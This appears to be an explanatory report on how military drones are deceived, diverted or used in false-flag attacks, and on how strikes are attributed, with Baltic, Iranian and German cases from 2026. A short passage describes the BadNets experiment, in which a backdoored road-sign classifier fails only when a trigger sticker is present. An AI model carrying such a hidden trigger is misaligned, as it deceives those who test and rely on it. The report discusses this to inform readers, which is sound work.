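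Research closer to military use has mostly tried to hide objects from detection software. In 2020 Dutch researchers digitally added patterns to aerial photographs of aircraft, which prevented software from detecting the aircraft. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Andrew Du and colleagues put printed patterns on or around real cars and photographed them from above. The patterns made the detector much less effective.

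These researchers generally designed their patterns with detailed knowledge of the software, which an enemy may not have. For this reason, a 2022 RAND study concluded that such attacks endangered the American military less than academic papers implied. Cruder tricks require no such knowledge. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a field test of an experimental sensor. Engineers had spent six days training it to recognise eight US Marines, who then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The sensor detected none of the eight.

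Russia has covered the wings of parked bombers with tyres, and an American official said in 2024 that this made it harder for computer vision to identify them as aircraft. It is unclear whether the tyres have saved any bombers. We have little evidence about how easily weapons in service can be fooled, because the published tests used research software or experimental equipment, and armies rarely publicise their weapons' weaknesses.

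### Taking over the controls or software

If a drone accepts commands without checking who sent them, anyone who imitates its controller can fly it. Police can buy devices that take over some hobby drones and land them. Military encryption makes this much harder. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 stealth drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his colleagues had cut its communications link and fed it a false position so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and neither side has proved its account.

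An enemy could also change the software before the weapon flies. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a program that read ordinary road signs about as well as an untampered one, but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. This was a laboratory experiment, but it shows how a weapon could pass 30,000 trials without revealing the tampering, because the program fails only when somebody supplies the trigger.

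### Defences and the problem of recall

An inertial navigation system calculates a drone's position from a known starting point by measuring its acceleration and turns. It uses no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam or spoof it, but its small errors accumulate. A heading that is wrong by one degree puts the drone about 9 km off course after 500 km and 17 km after 1,000 km. Visual navigation, which Ukrainian officials say the Russian V2U uses, can correct such errors, but it works poorly in fog and over open water, where the camera has few landmarks to match.

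A third defence is to authenticate the satellite signal. America's GPS encrypts its military signals, and since July 2025 Europe's Galileo has offered a free service that lets civilian receivers check that navigation data came from Galileo. Authentication makes a signal hard to forge, but it cannot stop jamming, and an enemy may still be able to mislead a receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them after a delay.

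The weapon safest from deception or redirection is one that ignores all outside signals after launch. But its own side cannot recall it either, even if the two governments agree a ceasefire while it is in the air or its operators realise they entered the wrong coordinates. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antenna for reaching an operator, was of this kind.

A drone could instead accept only a coded order to break off. An enemy without the code could not forge the order but could jam it, so programmers have to decide what the drone does when it loses contact. If it continues, jamming can make the attack impossible to cancel. If it breaks off, the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer, the weakness armies wanted to avoid by making drones more autonomous. A rule against exploding outside a set area helps only if the drone locates itself correctly, which spoofing prevents. The rule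 works better if the drone must also break off when its inertial and satellite positions disagree, but this will stop some attacks that would have succeeded.

### The stray drones of 2026

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its long-range attacks on Russia's Baltic ports, which handle nearly 40 per cent of the country's oil and gas exports, according to NDTV's *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia*. Two of these ports, Ust-Luga and Primorsk, are close to Estonia and Finland. As far as the public evidence shows, people chose the drones' destinations before launch, so these flights are better evidence about how an enemy can divert a weapon than about autonomous targeting.

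The first drone came down in southern Lithuania on the night of 23 March, after crossing Belarus. Early on 25 March another exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, and about an hour later a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Nobody was hurt and the station kept running, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland. The Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologised, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

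The most damaging incident was on 7 May, when drones struck a fuel depot near Rēzekne, 40 km inside Latvia. They damaged four empty oil tanks and again injured nobody. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that two drones entered the country, while *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (European Pravda, 2026) reports three, two of which hit the depot. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. The next day, Lithuanian members of parliament took shelter underground as another drone approached Vilnius.

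NATO jets shot down more drones over eastern Latvia in June and August. In the Latvian Ministry of Defence's announcement of the June incident, *Latvijas gaisa telpā sabiedroto iznīcinātāji notrieca ārvalstu bezpilota lidaparātu* ("Allied fighters shot down a foreign drone in Latvian airspace"), the armed forces attributed the drone's arrival to Russian electromagnetic warfare, and the ministry gave the same cause in August. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones crossed into the Baltic states on the night of 11 November. One of them flew over Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia.

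By 27 November, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones entering its airspace on 12 days, and six of the drones had come down there, including the one that the F-16 destroyed, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). The real number may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Latvia's armed forces said in June that seven drones had crashed in the country since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022, and warned against assuming that all of them were Ukrainian, the Latvian outlet Jauns reported.

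### Did Russia send them there on purpose?

Officials who blame Russia accuse it of different things. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said any Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states were there because of Russia's illegal attack on Ukraine, blaming Russia for starting the war. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, went further and said Russia was using electronic warfare to alter the drones' flight paths. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, made the most serious accusation, that Russia was "deliberately" redirecting the drones into Baltic airspace.

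There is good evidence that Russia interferes with satellite navigation in the region. Investigators have traced false signals to their source, and Nordic and Baltic governments have complained for years about disruption to aircraft and ships. This interference probably sent many of the drones off course, though Military Times points out that some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and small navigational errors grow over that distance. An uncorrected error of three degrees would put a drone more than 50 km off course after 1,000 km, enough to miss Ust-Luga and hit Auvere. Jamming alone could therefore explain some of the incidents if the drones fell back on poor inertial navigation.

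The evidence about intent is much weaker. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones that hit Rēzekne. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet, but Sybiha speaks for a country that is at war with Russia and had to explain to an ally why its drones had hit an oil depot. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it has intelligence that Russia is doing this deliberately, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check the claim. In May, a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation was still under way into how Russia was causing the deviations.

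A spoofer protecting a port only has to make drones miss it. To send a drone into Latvia on purpose, the spoofer would have to know roughly where the drone was and shift its false position in the right direction. A record of the positions the drone received, if it survived the crash, could help to show whether the drone was diverted deliberately. False positions that shifted steadily and pushed the drone towards the border would suggest that it was, whereas positions unrelated to its route would suggest a general defence.

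Martin Herem, Estonia's defence minister by November, was more cautious than Budrys. He listed human error, technical faults and Russian air defences as possible causes, and said nobody could give a substantiated explanation of why the drone of 11 November had left its course. He also noted that thousands of drones had attacked targets near Estonia, so the 39 were at most about 2 per cent of the total. Herem took this as a sign that Ukraine was not using Estonian airspace on purpose. The small share is also some evidence against a large Russian campaign to divert drones, although Russia might choose to divert only a few.

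Ukraine's own routes may have contributed. A senior Swedish military source said Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this and says it chooses routes that minimise the danger to its allies. The source's claim is plausible, since Herem says Russia refrains from firing in Estonia's direction, but even if it is true, it does not show that Ukraine meant its drones to cross the border.

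Russia has exploited the incidents. From March, its media claimed that the Baltic states were opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, which all three governments deny. On 19 May its foreign intelligence service alleged that Ukrainian drone troops were stationed at Latvian bases and added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known. Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* describes an effort to shift the political consequences of Ukraine's campaign onto Ukraine's supporters. Russia could do that whether or not it had steered any of the drones. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former Latvian defence official, suggested to *The Times* that Russia may have discovered that a few diverted drones cause a lot of disorder cheaply, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. If so, diverting drones could have gone from a side effect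 of Russia's defences to a deliberate tactic.

### How Latvia's government fell

The Rēzekne strike set off a political crisis because Latvia had not shot the drones down. Officials first said that they could not have guaranteed the safety of people on the ground. But the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said that drones must be shot down and that he and the head of the armed forces were responsible for it. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said he had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned under pressure from her on 10 May.

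Sprūds belonged to the Progressives, one of three parties in the coalition. According to PISM's *Attempts to form a new government in Latvia*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, the party accused Siliņa of removing its minister and choosing her adviser, a colonel, to succeed him without consulting it. Laizans and Sytas (2026) reported in *Latvian government loses majority in parliament over handling of Ukraine drone incidents* that the Progressives withdrew their nine votes on 13 May, which left her without a majority. Siliņa announced her resignation the next day, a week after the strike.

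OSW's *Latvia* (2026), from another Polish institute, calls the crash merely a catalyst for the government's fall, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the drones or Russian jamming caused it. The coalition had been quarrelling since autumn 2025, when parliament debated leaving the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women. Siliņa's alliance, New Unity, also joined the next government, under Andris Kulbergs of the opposition United List.

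New Unity then fell from 26 seats to seven in the October election, as Daily Baltic's *Siliņa may quit New Unity leadership as Krauze weighs leaving politics* (2026) reported. But its support had already dropped from 19 per cent in 2022 to about 10 per cent by early April, a month before Rēzekne. The drones probably had more effect on when the government fell than on whether it would lose power.

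### Three states in one strike

If Russian spoofing did divert the Rēzekne drones, one strike involved three states: Ukraine launched the drones, Russia diverted them and Latvia suffered the damage.

| Question about the Rēzekne strike | Answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who launched the drones? | Ukraine | Strong: Ukraine admitted it |
| Who sent them off course? | Probably Russia | Moderate: Russia interferes with navigation in the area |
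| Did anyone mean them to hit Latvia? | Unknown | Weak: mostly claims by interested governments |

A false radio signal leaves no mark on the wreckage, so investigators may find it much harder to identify the state that diverted the drone than the state that launched it. Latvia could have identified every part of the drone correctly and still blamed the wrong government for the strike.

It did not do so, largely because Ukraine is a friend that admitted the drones were its own and apologised. Latvian officials still avoided confirming the drones' origin for several days, although they reportedly had evidence of it. Vargulis says establishing responsibility for such an incident can take days. Between hostile countries, the victim might reject an apology as a lie, and several days would be a long time to wait during a crisis.

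A diversion would be more dangerous if the drone chose its own targets, because a drone searching for fuel tanks might find some in the wrong country. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates will usually hit a field if it goes astray. Most of the drones that strayed into the Baltic region and did not fly out again did so. A separate UNIAN report attributes some of the attacks in Latvia to an error by the drones' on-board AI, but it names no source, and the damage to fuel tanks at Rēzekne does not prove the claim.

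Diversion also lets a third party set two others against each other without firing a weapon of its own. It offers less control than capturing a drone and relaunching it under its old markings, which Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia might do. But diversion is easier to deny, because Russia can say, perhaps truthfully, that it was only defending its ports.

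## What is a false-flag drone attack, and has there been one?

A spoofer can divert only the drones that come within range of its transmitter. A state that stages an attack with its own weapon can choose the target and the day, and plan whom the victim will blame. Several governments have accused their enemies of doing this with drones, or of preparing to, but nobody seems to have proved a case in public yet.

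### What counts as a false flag

In a false-flag attack, the attacker arranges the evidence so that people blame a particular other party. In the 16th century the term was a figure of speech for lying about one's allegiance. People later applied it to warships that flew another country's colours to get close to their targets. In a drone attack, the false flag might be a copied design, a painted inscription, a forged serial number, or a genuine drone captured from the country the attacker wants to frame.

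People often confuse false-flag attacks with deniable attacks, stray weapons and false claims. In a deniable attack, the attacker hides its own role but frames nobody in particular. The Russian soldiers who seized Crimea's parliament in February 2014 wore no insignia, and Moscow at first denied they were its troops, but it had not dressed them as anyone else's. A stray weapon hits something its owner did not mean to hit, as when a Ukrainian drone struck the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station. A false claim describes an attack that never happened or misrepresents what did happen. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* gives the example of a fake video that circulated on Russian social media in 2017, alleging that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania.

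| | Did a weapon hit something? | Did its launcher intend that? | Who frames somebody else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-flag attack | Yes | Yes | The launcher |
| Deniable attack | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Stray weapon | Yes | No | Nobody |
| False claim | No, or not as described | – | Whoever makes the claim |

A drone deliberately diverted by spoofing does not fit neatly into the table. The side that launched it did not intend the strike, but the spoofer has framed that side with its own weapon.

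The motive for a false-flag attack also varies. A state may attack its own territory to justify a war it already wants, or a third party may attack one state while posing as another, hoping that the two will fight. Only the second kind of attack depends on deceiving the government that retaliates.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two other states. During the Cold War, the main fear of this kind was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) was an early academic treatment of the idea. No catalytic nuclear war ever happened, and many scholars came to think the idea was unworkable.

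Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that AI has made it more plausible that a third party could provoke a nuclear war between two other countries. A terrorist group would find it very hard to build a nuclear weapon, but it might trick two countries that already have them into fighting. In one scenario he sets out for the Modern War Institute, a group secretly interferes with the computer systems of two nuclear rivals so that each believes the other is responsible. One expects an attack and strikes first, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression and strikes back. Johnson calls this a double-sided catalytic attack.

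A third party will try to start a catalytic war only if it expects to gain from the war and stay out of it, and is willing to risk discovery, which could unite both targets against it. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had agents plant small firebombs at American and British-linked sites in Egypt, hoping that Britain would blame local extremists and keep its troops at the Suez Canal. One bomb caught fire in an agent's pocket, and Egypt arrested the group. Britain still withdrew its troops, and the scandal forced Israel's defence minister to resign.

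The third party also needs a weapon that the victim will believe came from the state being framed. Cheap drones have made this easier. To fake a raid by foreign soldiers, the third party needs uniforms, people who speak the right language and perhaps a body to leave behind, and any of the raiders may later talk. A drone only has to look like one of the framed state's, though people still have to prepare and launch it.

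Next, the victim has to be ready to blame the rival being framed. Most governments would not believe a friendly neighbour had bombed them, whatever the wreckage looked like. Finally, the victim must have too little time to check who attacked, or believe it does. A crisis tends to create both conditions at once, so a third party would do best to wait for one.

Only some of the conditions held in 2016, when the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the story and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. But there was no attack to answer and no deadline, and Israel's defence ministry denied the report. The minister's mistake was embarrassing but had no military consequences.

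Johnson's scenarios are invented, and they rely on hacked data, fake videos and false reports of missile movements rather than on drone strikes. A real explosion is harder to dismiss than a video, but it leaves wreckage that may expose whoever staged it. Johnson acknowledges that in such a crisis the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomats before anyone fired.

### Gleiwitz and Mainila

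The two best-known staged border incidents took place within three months of each other in 1939. On the night of 31 August, SS men posing as Poles seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local farmer known for his Polish sympathies, whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

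Much of what historians know about Gleiwitz comes from Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid. In an affidavit that prosecutors read to the International Military Tribunal (1945) at Nuremberg, he swore that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, had personally ordered him on or about 10 August to simulate the attack. The decision for war did not depend on the raid. According to the archive's description of *Second Speech by the Fuehrer on 22 Aug. '39* (Hitler, 1939), Hitler told his commanders that he would provide a propaganda incident to start the war and that victory mattered, not law.

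On 26 November 1939, shells landed near Mainila, a Soviet village close to the Finnish border. Pravda's *Outrageous Provocation of Finnish Warmongers* (1939) blamed Finland for seven shots that had killed four soldiers and wounded nine. Finland's envoy in Moscow replied the next day in *Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow* (Yrjö-Koskinen, 1939). He wrote that Finnish border guards had seen the shells land about 800 metres inside Soviet territory and judged from the sound that the gun was 1.5 to 2 km south-east of there. He added that Finland had no guns in position that could reach across the border.

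Yrjö-Koskinen also suggested that the shots might have been an accident during Soviet firing practice, and he proposed a joint inquiry under a 1928 agreement. The Soviet government rejected the inquiry, renounced its non-aggression pact with Finland and invaded on 30 November. Archives that Russia opened in the 1990s showed that detailed invasion plans had been ready by then. A Russian historian also found that the daily reports of Soviet units in the area recorded no casualties, so the four soldiers reported killed may never have existed.

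In both cases the state that staged the incident had already decided to fight, so neither incident started a catalytic war. Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to persuade their own people and, if possible, foreign governments that the other side had attacked first. They had little success abroad. Britain and France declared war on Germany within three days, and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union.

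An earlier case is closer to a war that no government chose. In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden in China, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy Manchuria. The government in Tokyo had not ordered this but soon accepted the result. But the officers already had enough control over their army to start a war, so they were not trying to trick it into one.

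### Iran's charge about the LUCAS drone

The United States has a cheap one-way attack drone, the LUCAS, that American engineers modelled on Iran's Shahed-136 and that looks very much like it. Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026), summarising a report by Defense One, dates the LUCAS's first use in combat to 28 February 2026, when American forces launched it at Iran alongside Tomahawk cruise missiles.

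Two weeks later, Iran's joint military command accused the United States and Israel of using the LUCAS to attack countries in the region and blame Iran. The Express Tribune's *Iran alerts region to US-Israel ‘deceptive, satanic’ drone plot to frame Tehran* (2026) reports that the command referred to recent attacks in Turkey, Kuwait and Iraq, and said Iran attacked only American and Israeli interests and always claimed its strikes in an official statement. The command's spokesman said the aim was to create a pretext for further military action against Iran, according to ARY News' *Iran alleges US, Israel of using ‘Shahed drone clones’ for false-flag operation* (2026).

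The two reports of the charge mention no wreckage, serial numbers or radar tracks that would support it. This weakens the charge only somewhat, because Kuwait, not Iran, holds the debris from an attack in Kuwait. Iran could have asked for a neutral inspection of the debris, much as Finland proposed a joint inquiry in 1939, but according to The Express Tribune it called for regional unity instead.

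There is strong evidence that Iran carried out many of the attacks of that month. In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), Kateryna Bondar counts 1,422 drones that the United Arab Emirates detected between 1 and 8 March. On 3 March the Emirates displayed wreckage they identified as coming from three Iranian types, the Shahed-136, the Shahed-107 and the Shahed-238. The LUCAS resembles only the Shahed-136. In Kuwait, one of the countries that Iran named, about half of the recorded strikes were missile strikes, which copied drones could not explain.

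None of this directly addresses the charge, which concerned a few attacks in the days before 15 March rather than the campaign as a whole. The Emirates' wreckage was from before then and came from a country that Iran did not name. The United States clearly had a suitable weapon, but it would have had much less motive to stage an attack in Kuwait, which Iran had already been attacking for two weeks, than in Turkey, a NATO member that had stayed out of the war. Iran's claim that it always takes responsibility for its attacks is also unreliable. It denied carrying out the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, which the United States and several European governments blamed on it. The charge could be true, but there is no public evidence for it.

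CSIS also describes debris in the Emirates that had markings from a factory in the Russian city of Izhevsk and may have come from a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed-136. Bondar treats this as a sign that Russia may be supplying drones to Iran, not that Russia attacked the Emirates. That explanation is much more likely, but attribution is harder now that at least three countries (Iran, Russia and the United States) make drones of this shape.

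### Captured drones and the crash in Moldova

Russia could frame Ukraine without building copies of Ukrainian drones, because it has captured real ones. In August 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on defence technology, published footage of a drone under Russian control and said that other countries needed to know about it. The Czech website natoaktual.cz, relaying a report by the Polish channel TVP World, adds that Poland had already warned of false-flag operations meant to divide NATO. Lithuania has given a similar warning.

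Even if the footage is genuine, it shows that Russia has Ukrainian drones, which doesn't prove that it plans to use them in a false-flag attack. Armies routinely collect enemy drones to study and often to reuse. Russia has accused Ukraine of the same kind of plan. In September 2025 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, repeated a claim that Ukraine planned to repair crashed Russian drones and fly them into Poland and Romania. Both countries certainly have each other's drones, so neither accusation is absurd, but neither government has shown that the other has carried out such a plan.

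The stray Ukrainian drones in the Baltic region make a Russian provocation easier but less useful. Estonia had counted 39 of them by late November, so one more drone that seemed Ukrainian would attract little suspicion. Arriving from Russian or Belarusian airspace would not necessarily expose it, because many of the real strays came from there too. But the real strays already cause quarrels between Ukraine and its allies, so Russia would be risking exposure for something it often gets without trying.

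In the summer of 2026 a drone with Ukrainian inscriptions crashed in Moldova. According to natoaktual.cz, the crash raised the question of whether electronic warfare had diverted the drone or Russia had captured and relaunched it. A simpler possibility is that an ordinary navigation fault took it across Moldova's long border with Ukraine. The inscriptions fit all three explanations, because they would be on the drone whoever launched it.

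Ukraine's records might help settle such a case. If its army had listed the drone as lost over Russia weeks before the crash, somebody else probably launched it the second time. But Ukraine would be giving evidence in its own defence, and a government that suspected it of lying would want to see the records made before the crash.

### The alleged attack on Putin's residence

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukraine had launched 91 drones overnight at a residence of President Putin in the Novgorod region, between Moscow and St Petersburg, and that air defences had destroyed them all. He added that Russia would reconsider its position in the peace talks and had already chosen targets for retaliation. Zelensky, who had met President Trump in Florida the day before to discuss a peace plan, called the story a complete fabrication.

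Russia offered more evidence than Iran later did. Its defence ministry published a map of the drones' routes and a video of a wrecked drone in the snow. It then gave an American military attaché a part that it described as the drone's navigation unit and said data on the part confirmed the target. But the CIA reportedly concluded that Ukraine had been aiming at a military site elsewhere in the region. Trump, who had heard about the attack from Putin, at first said he was very angry about it, but on 4 January he said he did not believe it had happened.

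If the CIA was right, Ukrainian drones flew towards the region, but Russia misstated their target. That would be a false claim rather than a false flag, because neither side says that Russia launched the drones. Russia might have misread the drones' course and believed its own accusation, though it had a clear interest in making it.

A false claim costs less than a staged attack and needs no accomplices in the field, but it can also have violent consequences. On 9 January Russia announced that it had fired an Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at western Ukraine in response to the alleged attack on the residence. As in 1939, the accusation probably served to justify something the accuser already wanted to do. Russia had first used an Oreshnik against Ukraine in 2024 and was bombing the country almost every night.

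### Has anyone proved a false-flag drone attack?

None of these cases is a proven false-flag drone attack, and there seems to be no proven case elsewhere. In May 2023, two drones exploded over the Kremlin. Ukraine denied responsibility, and several Western analysts suspected that Russia had staged the attack. The *New York Times* later reported that American intelligence agencies believed, with low confidence, that a Ukrainian unit had probably done it. The false-flag theory was therefore probably wrong, though it had seemed reasonable.

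No false-flag drone attack has been proven, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Proof of Gleiwitz came only after Germany had lost the war and its officers were prisoners. Decisive evidence about Mainila came from archives that opened more than 50 years after the incident. Cheap long-range drones have been common for only a few years, and the states most often accused still keep their records closed.

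Suppose that outsiders expose one false-flag drone attack in ten within a few years. If there had been five such attacks, the chance that all stayed secret would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If there had been 30, it would be about 4 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the Israeli operation in Egypt failed within weeks. But on any similar assumption, a handful of undiscovered attacks is quite possible, while a large number is unlikely.

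### How the possibility helps a guilty state

A state that has carried out an attack can deny it more easily if people know that someone else could have staged it. The United States copied Iran's Shahed-136 to make the LUCAS, a cheap drone that looks almost the same. Before the LUCAS existed, Iran would have had to explain how a drone shaped like a Shahed could have come from the United States. Now it can point to the LUCAS after any future attack.

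Russia's supporters made a similar argument in autumn 2025, after drones disrupted airports in Denmark and Germany. German police neither intercepted the drones nor found their pilots. Sergei Markov, a former adviser to Putin, told TRT World that European intelligence agencies and the Ukrainian army had flown the drones to create a pretext for stopping Russian oil tankers in the Baltic Sea. Linas Kojala, who heads a research centre in Vilnius, replied that nobody had produced concrete evidence for this. He thought the drones' targets and timing were more consistent with Russian involvement. Kojala's argument is stronger than Markov's, but both are circumstantial.

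Even if the victim and most of its allies disbelieve such a denial, it could prevent a joint response by making one ally hesitate. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 32 members can block a response. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of finding the denial credible enough to do so, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would block the response would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because allies share intelligence and put pressure on one another, so their decisions are not independent.

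Daria Daniels Skodnik, a former deputy commandant of the NATO Defence College, told TRT World that the only effective answer is to publish evidence quickly. That is good advice when there is evidence, but with the airport drones there was no wreckage to show. If a government makes an accusation and later has to withdraw it, the next denial becomes more believable.

Doubt about who carried out an attack can also prevent a war, because it gives the government that was attacked a defensible reason to wait. If the attack was a false flag, waiting is the right decision. But waiting also lets a guilty state escape punishment, which may encourage it to attack again.

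Innocent states suffer most from false denials. If the United States or Israel really had framed Iran in March 2026, Iran would have had good reason to issue the same statement. Few of its neighbours would have believed it, because they had just been through two weeks of real Iranian attacks.

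## How do investigators establish whose weapon it was?

Investigators start with the wreckage, which is usually enough to identify the weapon's maker. To identify who launched it, they need a flight path, a launch site or a suspect. They can seldom establish who gave the order without intercepted messages or a confession.

The best recent example is the investigation of the attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in eastern Germany. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives hit a parked An-124, a huge Ukrainian cargo aircraft of a type that carries military supplies from Leipzig to Ukraine. The explosives did not go off. Germany blamed Russia four weeks later, and in November police were still looking for one of the people involved.

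### The wreck

Investigators try to secure the wreck quickly, because anyone who handles it can destroy evidence or add some. Euronews' *Explosive drone at Leipzig airport* (2026) describes CCTV footage, first reported by *Die Zeit*, in which a drone flies into an aircraft's wing at about 7.30 p.m., bounces off and falls to the ground. Nobody noticed it for four hours, until an airport bus driver saw it and put his foot on it. The footage partly makes up for the delay and the contact, because it is hard to argue that somebody simply laid the drone beside the aircraft.

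Investigators next identify the design, serial numbers, explosive and fuse. A serial number may lead to a factory and then to a buyer, unless the attacker has filed it off or used common parts. According to Euronews, the explosive in the attempted strike on a Ukrainian An-124 was Semtex, which comes from the Czech Republic. TWZ's *Germany Formally Accuses Russia Of Attempted Drone Strike On Ukrainian An-124* (2026) reported that on 14 August investigators found another drone near the airport and traces of RDX, a military explosive. Semtex contains RDX, but so do many other military explosives. Czechoslovakia also exported Semtex widely during the Cold War, including hundreds of tonnes to Libya. The explosive therefore suggests a professional supplier but doesn't show which country it came from.

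Accounts differ on why the bomb failed. ABC News' *Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) cites an American intelligence source who said the trigger was disconnected, while other reports blame a faulty detonator. If somebody disconnected the trigger before launch, the attack may have been meant as a warning or for show. If the detonator failed, or the collision tore a wire loose, the attackers were trying to destroy the aircraft.

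If the drone's memory survives, it may hold a planned route, a take-off point or video. These can show where the drone came from and what its operators meant to hit, and so whether a strike was a mistake. But a spoofed drone records false positions, and anyone who has had the wreck can alter the data. Russia, for example, could have altered the data in the navigation unit from the alleged attack on Putin's residence, because it had recovered the unit itself. Investigators therefore compare the memory with records that the attacker could not have altered, such as another country's radar tracks.

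### The flight path and the launch site

A weapon's range limits where it could have come from. This settled the case of Przewodów, a Polish village about 6 km from Ukraine, where a missile killed two people on 15 November 2022 during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine. That evening the Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but it later withdrew the story. Poland's foreign ministry called the missile "Russian-made", which was roughly true but misleading, because it was a Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence missile, a type both armies used.

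The next morning President Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it was fired from Russia. Within a day of the explosion, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian missile that had missed its target. Zelensky at first said he had no doubt that the missile was not Ukrainian. In September 2023 the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that experts working for Polish prosecutors had confirmed Poland and NATO's early judgement. The missile could fly at most about 90 km, and no Russian launcher had been within that distance of the explosion.

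Range also undermined a claim of responsibility for an attack in Saudi Arabia. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the oil plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oilfield, cutting Saudi oil output by about half. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran supports, said they had carried out the attack with ten drones. The United States blamed Iran the same day. Four days later, Saudi officials displayed the remains of what they said were 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, which did not fit the Houthis' account well. The officials called the weapons Iranian but admitted they did not yet know the launch point.

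Reuters reported in December 2019 on an American assessment that one of the drones had passed a point about 200 km north-west of Abqaiq and had a maximum range of 900 km. If both figures are right, the drone had flown at most 700 km before it reached that point. Houthi territory is roughly 1,200 km from there, so the drone would have needed a range of about 1,400 km to come from Yemen. Even a large error in the estimated range would not change the result. Southern Iraq and south-western Iran are both well within 700 km of the point, so the calculation rules out Yemen but does not prove that the drone came from Iran.

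Britain, France and Germany nevertheless concluded on 23 September that Iran was responsible, because there was "no other plausible explanation". United Nations experts reported in January 2020 that the Houthis had not launched the attack. In June the UN secretary-general reported that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin. After nine months, there was strong public evidence that Iran had made the missiles and that the Houthis, who claimed the attack, had not launched it, but the evidence about the launch site was still circumstantial. Iran has always denied responsibility.

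Flight paths can mislead too. A cruise missile can turn in flight, so a hole in the north-west side of a tank does not prove that the missile was launched from the north-west. Small drones flying low may not appear on radar. No security system at Leipzig picked up the drone, and the police had to search for the launch site on the ground.

Radio signals can help with that search. A receiver that measures a signal's direction gives a line on the map, and two receivers in different places give two lines that cross at the transmitter. With an error of two degrees, the line is about 350 m off at 10 km, which is good enough for a police search. But the transmitter may only be a relay, with the pilot somewhere else. At Leipzig, investigators found an antenna in a tree, apparently put there to control the drones, but an autonomous drone would not have needed one.

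Police later found a suspected launch site on a track between the villages of Rabutz and Beuditz, and more suspected equipment near an industrial estate, as dpa-AFX's *Drohnenangriff in Leipzig* (2026) ("Drone attack in Leipzig") reported on 6 November. Police also published an AI-generated picture of a third, unidentified person riding an electric bicycle. This person had been in the area between 31 July and 4 August, wearing a thick jacket, a hood and black gloves even though it was midsummer.

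### People, money and earlier attacks

The Leipzig police found their first suspect through DNA. According to The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026), which draws on three German news organisations, one man's DNA was on the antenna and inside a tin that held explosives. The DNA matched records in Lithuania and Finland. The man, whom the German press calls Andrei K., was born in Belarus and had entered Germany on an Italian tourist visa.

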